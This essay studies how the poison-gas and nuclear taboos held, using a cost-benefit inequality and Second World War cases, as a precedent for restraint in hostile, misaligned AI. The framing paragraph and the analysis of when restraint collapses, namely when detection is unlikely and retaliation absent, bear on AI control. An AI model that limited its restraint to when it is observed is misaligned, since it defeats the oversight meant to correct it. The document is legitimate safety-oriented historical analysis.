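# Nuclear and chemical weapons taboos as precedents for restraint in hostile AI systems

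## What a weapons taboo is and what could hold it in place

A weapons taboo is a shared belief that using a certain weapon is wrong in itself, strong enough to shape which options leaders consider. The two best-known taboos are those on poison gas and nuclear weapons. Armies used gas on a vast scale in the First World War and only occasionally afterwards, and no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Over the same decades, states that owned these weapons fought long wars, lost some of them, and killed enemies in enormous numbers by other means, so peace does not explain the restraint.

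These cases bear on whether a generally hostile actor can be relied on to keep refusing one kind of act. The question now interests people who work on AI too, because some proposals for misaligned AI (systems whose aims differ from what their developers intended) depend on such a restraint surviving when the system's other aims have gone wrong. History helps answer it only if we can tell what held the restraint in place. If a general holds back gas shells because the enemy has them too, we can't infer that a general would hold them back against an enemy that has none.

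### Taboo, tradition and firebreak

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) defined the taboo as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons, meaning use before the enemy has used them. The taboo is the belief about the behavior, not the behavior itself, so eighty years without a nuclear attack do not prove that a taboo exists. Leaders could have held back for non-moral reasons.

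Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that nuclear non-use resembles the taboos anthropologists study because it is a prohibition on something dangerous, and people expect awful consequences if anyone breaks it. It also has a bright line between use and non-use. Tannenwald admits that the word "taboo" fits imperfectly, since states may own nuclear weapons and openly prepare to use them, which would be strange for a taboo object. Tannenwald defends the term on the grounds that leaders themselves began to speak of a taboo in the early 1950s, when hardly any record of non-use existed, and that such a belief can affect choices simply because people hold it.

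T. V. Paul, another political scientist, thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Paul (2009) compares nuclear use with incest and cannibalism, which societies punish and people seldom even discuss. Nuclear-armed states, by contrast, have military strategies that call for using nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, and their leaders considered doing so in several crises. Paul prefers to speak of a tradition of non-use, a habit of restraint that states keep up because breaking it would damage their reputations. A nuclear attack would make the attacker look bad, signal the wrong intentions and set a precedent that others might follow. Each time states held back, they also added to the reasons for holding back the next time.

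Paul seems to have the stronger case on the dictionary sense of "taboo", and Tannenwald partly concedes this by calling the prohibition not yet fully robust. The more important disagreement is about how the restraint could end. Paul (2010) argues in *Taboo or tradition?* that states can alter a tradition if material and political circumstances push them to, and saw the United States, Russia, Britain and France already widening the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons. A belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong in itself should be less sensitive to circumstances, especially the chance of getting away with it.

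A firebreak is a clear line between kinds of weapon that both sides recognize without an explicit agreement. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In a passage that Paul quotes, he described "a jointly recognized expectation that they may not be used", which persists even when a government has declared itself ready to use nuclear weapons and would gain a tactical advantage. One reason to draw the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, rather than between large and small explosions, is that an enemy can easily recognize the rule "no nuclear weapons", whereas "only small ones" offers no obvious place to stop. Game theorists call such a rule a focal point because each side settles on it expecting the other to do the same. Two governments could therefore keep a firebreak without either holding any moral belief about the weapons. Tannenwald objects that focal points have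 to be created. Several American commanders of the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary ones, and people had to draw the line and then maintain it while engineers built smaller and smaller warheads.

### What the law forbids

Lawyers have drawn lines of their own. The main ones, in order of date:

- The Hague rules of 1899 and 1907 outlawed poison in war, and a Hague declaration of 1899 outlawed shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had developed such shells.
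- The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their possession.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States keep nuclear weapons pending disarmament and forbids them to all its other members.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids making, keeping or using chemical weapons and obliges its members to admit inspectors.
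- New START, a treaty of 2010, capped the strategic nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. It expired on 5 February 2026.
- The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states adopted in 2017, forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

The Geneva Protocol is weaker than it looks. Price (1995) explains in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* that most states joined with reservations under which the protocol would cease to bind them toward any power that violated it. The reservations turned a ban on use into a promise of no first use, and left retaliation in kind (answering an attack with the same type of weapon) open to everyone. By contrast, delegates at The Hague passed the old ban on poison without substantive discussion, apparently because nobody thought it needed a reason. They did argue over the ban on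 gas shells, which the American delegation rejected at both conferences.

New START lapsed in February 2026, leaving strategic arsenals without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reported that Washington had not responded to a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's central limits informally. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time running. An important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

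On 19 November Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called this useful but far from enough. The same three powers, with Britain and France, had affirmed the same in 2022, and no negotiations on limits were under way.

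The 2017 nuclear ban treaty held its first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December. It then had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026), a repost of a United Nations story. No nuclear-armed state is among them. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, and agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. In the declaration, quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they dismissed nuclear deterrence as a fallacy.

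These treaties bear less on the use of nuclear weapons than the headlines suggest. New START limited the number of weapons but did not forbid their use, and the members of the ban treaty renounced weapons they did not have. No nuclear-armed state has joined a treaty that bans nuclear use outright. The World Court advised in 1996 that nuclear use would "generally" be unlawful, but could not say whether that held for a state whose survival was at stake. The law against chemical weapons is much firmer, but states have broken it more often, an irony that Paul notes. A plausible reason is that a government can deny a gas attack but not a nuclear explosion.

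### Five explanations in one inequality

Scholars have offered five main explanations for restraint: fear of retaliation, concern for reputation, institutions, an aversion that belongs to the actor's own identity, and expedience, meaning that the weapon was of little use at the time. They are easier to compare on one line. An actor uses the weapon when

B > R + C + M

B is the benefit of using the weapon over the best alternative. A deadly weapon can have a small B if artillery would do the job nearly as well. R is the expected harm from retaliation, which is the chance that the enemy or its allies hit back because of the weapon, multiplied by the harm they would do. C is the expected loss from penalties and damage to reputation, which is the chance of being found out multiplied by the size of the loss. M is the actor's internalized aversion to using the weapon, which would remain even if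 nobody could find out or punish the actor.

Expedience is then a low B. Institutions work by raising C, so they need no separate term. Inspectors make discovery more likely, a treaty settles in advance what counts as a breach, and sanctions increase the penalty. Tannenwald mentions a subtler effect, that every new agreement adds another forum where a government would have to defend its decision. Paul borrows a distinction from James March and Johan Olsen that divides the terms on the right-hand side. R and C belong to a "logic of consequences", in which the actor asks what will happen next, and M belongs to a "logic of appropriateness", in which the actor asks what someone like itself may do.

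General hostility raises B, because an actor that wants its enemy destroyed counts the enemy's losses as gains and so values the weapon more. This does not lower R or C, and a hostile actor may or may not have a low M. Hostility alone therefore does not determine whether the restraint will hold.

Take a commander who is weighing the use of gas against dug-in troops. All the numbers below are invented and the unit is arbitrary.

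| Situation | B | R | C | M | R + C + M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy also has gas (0.8 chance of a reply costing 50); use is easy to detect (0.9 chance of a penalty of 20) | 30 | 40 | 18 | 5 | 63 | Restraint |
| Enemy has no gas and no means of reprisal | 30 | 0 | 18 | 5 | 23 | Use |
| Same enemy, but a treaty doubles the penalty to 40 | 30 | 0 | 36 | 5 | 41 | Restraint |
| Same treaty, but the chance of detection falls to 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | Use |
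| Detection still unlikely, but the enemy now has good masks | 8 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | Restraint |

If detection is unlikely and the enemy has no masks, the commander's aversion would have to reach 26, instead of 5, to prevent the attack. Once the enemy has masks, the commander does not attack, and an observer who didn't know about the masks might well attribute this restraint to the commander's conscience.

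The inequality helps keep track of the terms and, when all but one are close to zero, shows which one must explain the restraint. Nobody can measure M and R on a common scale, and leaders seldom do the calculation.

### Telling the explanations apart

If fear of retaliation (R) explains restraint, a state should show none toward an enemy that cannot retaliate, and should abandon it once the enemy strikes first. The Geneva reservations put this logic into law. Tannenwald grants that deterrence explains well why the superpowers did not attack each other with nuclear weapons after the late 1950s, but lists cases it cannot explain. The United States used no nuclear weapons after 1945, although for about ten years it had first a monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage. Britain used none against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using any. Non-nuclear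 states also kept attacking nuclear ones. Iraq fired on Israel and on American forces in 1991, although those two countries had some 20,000 warheads between them. R therefore cannot fully explain nuclear restraint, but these cases do not show which of the other terms explain the rest.

If concern for reputation is what restrains a leader, that leader will hold back while allies and neutrals are watching, but will be tempted by small doses, deniable methods and chemical agents that resemble permitted ones, and will lie if caught. Paul thinks reputation is the main cause of nuclear non-use, with a sense of obligation playing a growing part over the decades.

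C usually depends on someone else's M, because an ally recoils from a gas attack only if the ally, or its voters, think gas is wrong. Tannenwald traces the nuclear taboo largely to a worldwide protest movement, non-nuclear states and the United Nations, which pressed for it while the American government resisted. Paul gives more credit to the great powers, which he argues partly invented the tradition to make their monopoly look legitimate. On either account, a belief can restrain an actor that doesn't hold it. This matters for hostile actors because a government with no aversion to a weapon could observe the taboo for decades, until it stopped caring what others thought or found a way to act unseen.

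If institutions matter, restraint should tighten when a treaty enters into force or inspectors arrive, loosen when the arrangement lapses, and differ between members and non-members who face similar enemies. Public revulsion does not usually change on the day a state ratifies a treaty, so timing helps to separate the two sources of C.

If expedience explains the restraint, states never give up anything for its sake. Their records should be full of discussion of wind, masks, and shortages of bombs or aircraft, and they should use the weapon as soon as those problems go away. Writers on the laws of war have long suspected that states ban only what they do not need. In his notes, Price quotes one who wrote in 1928, "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". Paul replies, for nuclear weapons, that tactical conditions have varied a great deal since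 1945 while the restraint has not. His point is fair but not conclusive, since B could have been low for a different reason each time. The favored counterexample in Tannenwald's 2007 book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, is the 1991 Gulf War, when a small nuclear weapon would have been useful against Iraqi troops in the desert and would have killed few civilians. Much of the dispute over American nuclear decisions is about whether B was high in such cases.

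Only internalized aversion predicts restraint when the actor loses something by it and gains nothing in return. This aversion should lead leaders to refuse to use the weapons as firmly in closed meetings as in speeches, even against a helpless enemy.

The sharpest test is a case where retaliation is impossible and secrecy is likely. R is then zero and C is close to zero, which leaves only B and M to compare. If the actor uses the weapon, its aversion was smaller than the benefit, whatever it had said in public. If the actor refrains, one still has to show that the weapon would have helped, because a low B produces the same result.

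Cases in which an actor could have used a weapon secretly are rare. A nuclear attack could hardly stay secret, so nuclear history offers almost none, and most of the evidence has to come from chemical weapons and poisons. The record also omits secret attacks that were never discovered, so it will make actors look more restrained under secrecy than they were.

### Options that nobody considers

Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas shape what states want and how they see themselves, have a more basic objection. The inequality applies only once a state is considering an option. A taboo may keep the state from considering it at all, in which case there is no B to estimate.

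Tannenwald separates the effects of a norm along these lines. Regulative effects restrain an actor who might otherwise use the weapon, and M represents them tolerably well. Constitutive effects come earlier. They define which weapons count as "conventional" and which as "weapons of mass destruction", and what it means to be a civilized state. Tannenwald writes that norms "shape realms of possibility". Making M infinite would reproduce the outcome but not the process, because a leader with infinite M would still consider a plan to use the weapon before rejecting it, while under a full taboo no staff officer would write one.

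The same objection applies to the other terms, which may depend on the norm. A government may refrain because it has no suitable bombs, and it may have no suitable bombs because earlier ministers thought it indecent to order them. Its restraint would look like expedience, even though the norm had lowered B years earlier.

Putting one category of weapon off limits can also let others escape scrutiny, because people focus on the forbidden weapon. Tannenwald calls these permissive effects. In Vietnam, the United States used riot-control agents and defoliants and maintained, as Price notes, that this was not chemical warfare. It also dropped conventional bombs equal in tonnage to dozens of Hiroshimas. This is a problem for anyone hoping to rely on a narrow restraint, because actors can observe it fully and still cause harm by other means.

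The objection does not apply to every period. In her own book, Tannenwald describes American officials in the 1950s talking openly, and apparently seriously, about using nuclear weapons, but finds little serious discussion of it by the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If that is right, the kind of taboo that keeps leaders from even considering a weapon grew over time, and it is reasonable to describe leaders in the years before it as weighing costs and benefits. For later years, the evidence is harder to interpret, because leaders leave no papers about using a weapon whether they find it unthinkable or useless. To tell which, a historian needs to know whether anyone had earlier studied the weapon and concluded that it was not useful.

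## Poison gas in the Second World War

The generals who fought the Second World War knew what gas could do, because armies had used it for more than three years of the First. On 22 April 1915 the German army released about 170 tons of chlorine against French, Algerian and Canadian troops near Ypres, in Belgium. The British cabinet promptly approved gas attacks in return, and both sides moved on to phosgene and then, in 1917, to mustard gas, as The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* recounts. Gas caused roughly 1.29 million casualties. According to Mattox's *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, about 93 percent of them survived, though about 12 percent had permanent disabilities. Gas did not break the stalemate in the trenches, but Fritz Haber, the chemist who had led Germany's gas program, predicted in 1919 that no army in a future war could ignore it.

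No army used poison gas as a matter of policy on the battlefields of Europe during the Second World War. The United States produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents during the war, Germany about 70,000 and Britain about 40,000, according to American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II*. Britain and Germany promised each other at the start of the war not to use gas first, but both still expected it to be used.

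### British and American decisions

In the summer of 1940, Britain came close to breaking its promise not to use gas first. On 15 June, when a German invasion seemed imminent, the head of the army, Sir John Dill, proposed using gas against enemy troops on the landing beaches, whether or not the Germans had used it. The Director of Home Defence objected that Britain would lose the moral advantage of keeping its pledges, and that retaliation would be very serious on a crowded island. Dill's own chief of staff, Major General Henderson, wrote that some of them would "begin to wonder whether it really mattered which side won". Henderson was plainly expressing an internalized aversion to gas, even while the country's survival was in doubt.

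Winston Churchill, the prime minister, sided with Dill and saw no need to wait for the enemy to use gas first. By May 1941 the plans extended to neutral Ireland. Churchill was more cautious about gas attacks on German civilians. "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply," he wrote on 28 September 1940, in a minute that the air staff copied into the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940). Perhaps he regarded a landing on British soil as an exception, or perhaps he changed his mind as the invasion scare faded. The Germans never landed, so Britain never had to decide whether to use gas first.

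In the summer of 1944, German flying bombs were falling on London, and Churchill worried that the Allied armies might get stuck in Normandy. On 6 July he sent General Hastings Ismay, his military adviser, a four-page minute asking for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using poison gas would be worthwhile. He would use it only if it was a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. He thought the British could probably deliver twenty tons for every German one. He dismissed the moral objection as a matter of fashion, like the length of skirts. Everybody had used gas in the last war without a complaint from the Church, he argued, while the bombing of open cities, regarded as forbidden then, was now routine. He believed the Germans had never been more tempted to use gas than against the Normandy beaches, and he was sure that only fear of retaliation had stopped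 them.

The chiefs of staff replied at the end of July. Their papers listed the German cities with more than 100,000 people, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated that the air force had enough mustard gas to contaminate about 900 square miles. But the chiefs advised against using gas, arguing that it would divert bombers from more damaging raids, would not be decisive, and would probably lead Germany to retaliate against England and possibly against Allied prisoners. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

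Moral objections played little part in the decision. Lewis (2013), in *Churchill and Gas*, points out that the chiefs excluded all moral considerations and argued on military grounds. Because Churchill had asked them to do this, the lack of moral argument is weak evidence of what they felt. It is better evidence about Churchill, whose own aversion (M in the inequality) must have been close to zero. The chiefs stopped him by telling him that B was low and R was high.

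American policy began with an argument over whether to make any public statement. The United States had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it, so the treaty did not bind it. Soon after Pearl Harbor, Secretary of State Cordell Hull proposed a public promise to observe its ban on gas anyway. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, replied that "the only deterrent is fear of our retaliation" and that a promise might look like weakness to Germany and Japan.

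President Franklin Roosevelt combined the two positions. In June 1943 he declared that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas, and that "we shall under no circumstances resort to the use of such weapons" unless the enemy used them first. He also promised "full and swift retaliation in kind" on munition centers, seaports and other military targets throughout the offender's territory, according to the press report in Papers Past's *Gas Warfare*. Grey River Argus' *No Gas Warfare* (1943) reported that Berlin radio denied the Axis intended to use gas and accused the "Anglo-Saxons" of preparing an alibi for using weapons that international agreements forbade.

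Roosevelt's pledge also influenced his own government. Some military planners did not seriously consider gas because they knew he opposed it, so they never wrote proposals that might have led him to reconsider. Tannenwald attributes a similar effect to a full taboo, but here it came from the known views of one president, who died in April 1945.

### What Hitler heard about nerve agents

The German evidence is thinner, and much of it comes from men on trial. In testimony printed in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*, Otto Ambros, an executive of the chemical company IG Farben who directed a committee on chemical weapons, described a conference with Hitler on 15 May 1943. Ambros reported that stocks of most agents were less than half of what the General Staff required. Hitler kept asking what the other side had. He accepted that countries with petroleum could make more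 mustard gas, but believed Germany had a monopoly on tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than the gases of the First World War.

Ambros disagreed, saying that tabun had appeared in print as early as 1902, that related substances were in the patent literature, and that the chemistry was probably known abroad. According to the transcript on the history website PHDN, he then warned that if Germany used these gases, other countries would soon make them in much larger quantities.

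Hitler was wrong to think the Allies could match Germany's tabun. Neither Britain nor the United States had it, and they learned of it only when they captured German stocks in 1945. His mistake may be part of the reason Germany left tabun unused. It may not have been decisive, since the Allies could have answered with enormous quantities of mustard gas and phosgene, but it shows that R depends on what an actor believes about its enemy. A well-informed German spy could have lowered R overnight without any change in the Allied arsenals.

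Ambros said that Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann favored gas warfare, and that he and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, stopped another attempt in August 1944. Speer claimed to have restricted supplies to the factories making new gases, against Hitler's wishes. He added that military circles opposed gas because of Allied air superiority, as Papers Past's *War Crime Trials* reported in 1946. In February 1945 Goebbels urged Hitler to leave the Geneva Convention and fight on without regard to any international agreement. According to Speer's testimony, in a transcript held by Harvard Law School, the idea failed because military leaders resisted it.

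Both witnesses, Ambros and Speer, portrayed their own roles favorably. They differ on Hitler, as Ambros said he did not want to use gas, while Speer said he wanted production to continue. They agree that those who advised against using gas did so because they expected the Allies to hit back harder.

Germany also had practical reasons not to use gas. Legro (2000) writes in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that many of its newest agents were not in deliverable form when the war began. Raw materials then ran short, and early victories made gas seem unnecessary. *Poison Gas in War*, a wartime article in The New Republic, pointed out that mustard gas would have held up the Germans themselves if they had put it on ground they meant to cross. Practical considerations can explain much of Germany's restraint while its army was advancing, but not its restraint in Normandy, since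 an American chemical-warfare expert later concluded that German gas could have delayed the invasion by six months.

### Ethiopia and China

Italy and Japan used gas in these years against enemies that had none. Italy had joined the Geneva Protocol, but used mustard gas extensively during its conquest of Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions over the invasion and lifted them once the conquest was complete. According to a history quoted in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, the American military denied there was anything to learn from gas used "against a totally unprepared enemy in a colonial war".

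The Japanese army secretly began making gas in 1929 and used it extensively in China, as *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* recounts. The subject came up briefly at the Tokyo war crimes trials, but no court held those responsible to account.

Japanese orders from 1940 and 1941 offer an unusually clean comparison. In July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved a request to authorize gas for the commander in southern China. A year later, when the army moved into southern French Indochina, its chief of staff explicitly forbade gas. Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a blog post quoting a history of the period, says the likely reason is that the high command did not want gas used against Western nations able to retaliate in kind. This motive is an inference, but the army, the weapon and the emperor were the same in both cases.

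China had powerful allies that might have retaliated on its behalf. In *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas*, Roosevelt (1942) warned that the United States would treat further gas attacks on China "as though taken against the United States". Reports of scattered attacks kept arriving, but he did not retaliate. He and his advisers attributed the attacks to local commanders. American Heritage accepts this explanation, though Hirohito's approval in 1940 suggests that at least one commander had permission from the highest level.

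In 1942 the British army had reports that left little doubt that Japan had used gas in China. It preferred to ignore them, because British retaliation might have led to gas attacks on India. When officers in the Middle East warned in late 1940 that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, the War Office rejected their proposal to threaten retaliation and ordered that any attack receive no publicity.

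The stigma against poison gas did not extend beyond Europe, so it gave Ethiopians and Chinese little protection. In 1936 the mere suggestion that someone might use gas in the Spanish Civil War led Britain to send diplomats to warn of grave consequences. Churchill had expressed the attitude behind this difference in 1919, when he wrote that he was strongly in favor of using gas against "uncivilised tribes", though he added that it need not be the deadliest kind.

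### The Pacific, where Japan had little gas

The United States could have used gas against Japan at relatively small risk. Japan had produced only about 7,500 tons of chemical agents, an eighteenth of the American total, and by 1945 it had lost control of the air. Its troops often fought to the death from caves and bunkers, and the American general Alden Waitt called gas the most promising weapon against cave defenses.

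The American debate over using gas became serious after the battle of Tarawa, which caused more than 3,400 American casualties in four days in November 1943. Major General William Porter, head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service, argued that gas could shorten the war and that American air superiority ruled out Japanese reprisals. The *New York Daily News* agreed. About three-quarters of Americans opposed using gas first, and Time's *Should the U.S. Use Gas?* reported that readers shuddered at an editorial calling for the use of gas.

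Porter's superiors refused. General Thomas Handy replied that if the United States used gas in the Pacific, Germany might use it on the troops who were about to land in France. When General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wanted to use gas in the invasion of Okinawa in early 1945, the British objected on similar grounds. Until Germany surrendered, then, deterrence protected Japanese soldiers, but it came mostly from Germany.

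That protection ended on 8 May 1945. General Joseph Stilwell soon recommended using gas in the invasion of Japan. Marshall told Stimson on 29 May that gas was "no less inhumane than phosphorus and flame throwers", and General Douglas MacArthur saw no reason not to use it at once. Army planners judged that Japan could retaliate only to a limited extent against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. They noted that polls showed support for gas near 40 percent and rising, and they proposed "a program of education" to overcome the remaining prejudice.

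Marshall circulated the paper among the service chiefs and apparently never took it to the new president, Harry Truman. The clearest opposition came from Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff. In 1944 he had told Roosevelt that gas and germ warfare "would violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of". Now he reminded Marshall of Roosevelt's pledge. The navy trusted blockade and bombing, and its chief, Admiral Ernest King, thought that no chemical matched high explosive pound for pound. The air force was busy burning Japanese cities. It had earlier rejected a plan to attack rice fields with mustard gas because it wanted its bombers for targets where the effect was more certain.

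The government could have tried to hide a policy reversal by accusing Japan of using gas first, but a top-secret army report considered such a "framed incident" unlikely to stay hidden for long. American Heritage concludes that, by mid-1945, the damage to American prestige would have outweighed the military gain. Even Marshall described gas as useful but never said it was necessary.

In the inequality, R had become small, but B was modest, C was high, and M was large for a few men such as Leahy. The balance held for about three months, until Japan surrendered. That was a short test, and according to American Heritage, Truman might well have given in to pressure to use gas if the war had continued into the winter. The atomic bomb, which Truman later called "far worse than gas", helped to end the war.

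### Deterrence, military culture and stigma

Lewis attributes the absence of gas from the battlefield entirely to mutual deterrence. The record gives him a good deal of support when examined opponent by opponent.

| Who might have used gas, and on whom | Could the enemy answer in kind? | Did they use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy on Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Japan on China | Hardly | Yes |
| Japan on Western forces | Yes | No, as far as policy went |
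| Germany on Britain and the United States | Yes | No |
| Britain and the United States on Germany | Yes | No |
| United States on Japan before 8 May 1945 | Weakly, but Germany might have | No |
| United States on Japan after 8 May 1945 | Weakly | No |

Fear of retaliation does not easily explain Germany's restraint during its collapse, since a government about to lose everything should have had little left to fear. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, describes the Wehrmacht becoming more cautious as the end approached. It gave chemical stocks priority in scarce transport, to keep them away from any incident that might provoke the Allies. It also proposed telling the Allies where the depots were, but Hitler vetoed the idea. Some historians suggest that he ordered gas attacks in the last days and that his officers did not carry them out, but the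 evidence is weak. If he did, the threat of retaliation still deterred the officers when it no longer deterred him, since they had reason to care what happened to German cities, and to themselves, after the surrender.

Legro notes that between the wars, governments had condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and poison gas. In 1939 Britain and Germany wanted limits on all three, and using any of them could lead to painful retaliation. The limits on submarines and bombing collapsed, but the limit on gas survived. Legro's own explanation for the difference is military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight.

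Legro argues that gas suited no military's way of fighting. The German army relied on speed and encirclement, and contaminated ground and bulky chemical equipment would have hindered both. British army officers disliked the technical specialists and civilian chemists involved in gas warfare, and the Royal Air Force wanted its bombers to carry explosives and incendiaries instead. But the air force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland, and when a dozen German aircraft hit London by mistake in August 1940, killing four people, Britain responded by bombing Berlin.

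Isolated gas incidents did not lead to wider gas warfare. Polish troops used mustard gas while defending a bridge at Jaslo in 1939 and killed several Germans. The German command assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the episode as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard burns, but their superiors judged the evidence insufficient. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying mustard bombs in the harbor of Bari, Italy. About 1,000 civilians died in the raid, many of them from the gas, and the Allies tried to cover up the gas release. At Anzio a German shell set off an Allied chemical depot, and gas drifted toward the German lines. The Allied commander sent word that it was an accident, and his German counterpart believed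 him.

Legro compared the theories on seven cases of escalation or restraint. His own theory matched all seven outcomes, while the usual assumption that armies push for escalation matched three. He already knew the outcomes when he described the cultures, so the perfect match is weaker evidence than it seems. An army that fears retaliation will also explain accidents away, and Halder seems to have feared starting a gas war. Better evidence for Legro's theory comes from 1944, when the British chiefs still refused to accept that Japan had used gas in China, even though India was no longer in danger.

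American behavior in 1945 does not fit easily with a cultural account. The army had shown little enthusiasm for Porter's ideas in 1943, yet eighteen months later, after several bloody island battles, its chief of staff was lobbying for them. This sort of distaste seems to last only while an army's preferred methods are working with tolerable losses. It may also have had moral or legal roots. Price's notes cite German specialists who thought that legal restraints were part of the reason gas had a low priority in Germany. If so, some of what Legro calls culture was stigma that had affected the armies years earlier through their budgets.

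In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) accepts that fear of retaliation largely restrained Hitler, but denies that fear or uselessness can explain the whole history of gas weapons. He also emphasizes the stigma against them. Other new weapons horrified armies at first, but armies got used to them and adopted them. This process stopped with gas, partly because the Hague declaration had already singled it out, and partly because civilians, whom gas had seldom reached in the First World War, never became accustomed to it.

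His account fits Washington in 1945 better than the others do. Marshall's staff were right that burning a man alive in a cave is no kinder than gassing him, but they still expected to have to re-educate the public before using gas. Most of the senior men in the debate treated the stigma as a political cost, which makes it C rather than M, although Leahy and Henderson felt the stigma themselves. It did not prevent the use of gas in Ethiopia or China, and it did not sway Churchill.

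Price is most persuasive when he argues that non-use in the Second World War later strengthened the stigma against gas, whatever the reasons for it. When American senators discussed Iraq's gas attacks decades later, someone remarked that even Hitler had not used gas, though nobody present knew why.

### The gas chambers

The remark was true only of the battlefield. Hitler's regime murdered millions of people in its camps, a large share of them with gas, while the German army kept its gas shells in storage. Any explanation of the army's restraint also has to account for the use of gas in the camps.

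American Heritage suggests that Hitler may have remembered his own gassing as a soldier in 1918. The camps make it very hard to believe that he was averse to killing with gas in general, but he could have dreaded its use on soldiers like himself without caring what it did to people he despised. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the regime gassed Jews because they could not retaliate. Nobody was willing to retaliate on their behalf either. When petitioners urged Roosevelt to threaten Germany with gas unless the killing stopped, the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided the matter was not in "their cognizance".

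Some perpetrators may also not have thought of the gas chambers as chemical warfare, so the rule against it never came up. The taboo would then not have applied to the atrocity because the killing was not a use of weapons in war. Under both this explanation and Lewis's, the restraint covered enemy soldiers and cities but not prisoners.

Restraint can therefore last without moral conviction. Germany fought a war of extermination for more than five and a half years without using gas in battle, though Hitler had no scruples about gassing the helpless. He believed that the enemy could retaliate, perhaps with nerve agents, and the officers and officials who would have had to carry out an attack feared retaliation too. Where that fear was absent, in the camps and in Ethiopia and China, nothing else prevented the use of gas.

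Churchill's case suggests a second weakness, which applies even when the victims are not helpless. He had no moral objection to gas, so a calculation against using it could only postpone the question. When he gave way to his chiefs of staff on 29 July 1944, he told them to bring the matter up "again when things get worse".

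## American decisions on nuclear use, from Korea to Iran

In August 1945 few people in Washington thought the atomic bomb needed a rule of its own. Stimson later wrote that it had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons of modern war". American incendiary bombs had already killed at least 80,000 people in Tokyo in one night. About 86 percent of Americans polled shortly after the war approved of the atomic attacks.

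Some people were already comparing the bomb with poison gas. In June 1945 a committee of atomic scientists, arguing for alternatives to dropping it on Japan, suggested that public opinion might one day make it as unusable as gas. After the war, the War Department tried to play down reports of radiation deaths, apparently because officials feared the comparison with gas, as Tannenwald argues. A former assistant to Stimson wrote in 1946 that the height of the explosion was meant to avoid any charge of using poison gas. The historian Barton Bernstein thinks this is probably untrue, since officials had given radioactivity little thought before Hiroshima, but the claim shows what they worried about afterwards.

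Truman was ambivalent about nuclear weapons. The day after Nagasaki he halted the atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". He later refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, saying "this isn't a military weapon". But he also began an enormous nuclear buildup and made the weapons central to American defense strategy.

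### Korea, 1950 to 1953

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and at the end of November Chinese troops joined the war by surprise and threatened the American-led forces with disaster. MacArthur, who commanded those forces, called for nuclear weapons. General Kenneth Nichols, probably the Pentagon's leading authority on nuclear weapons, also lobbied for them, as did General James Gavin, who wanted small bombs for the battlefield. The generals hoped to destroy masses of enemy troops, and military leaders believed that widening the war to air bases in Manchuria would require nuclear weapons.

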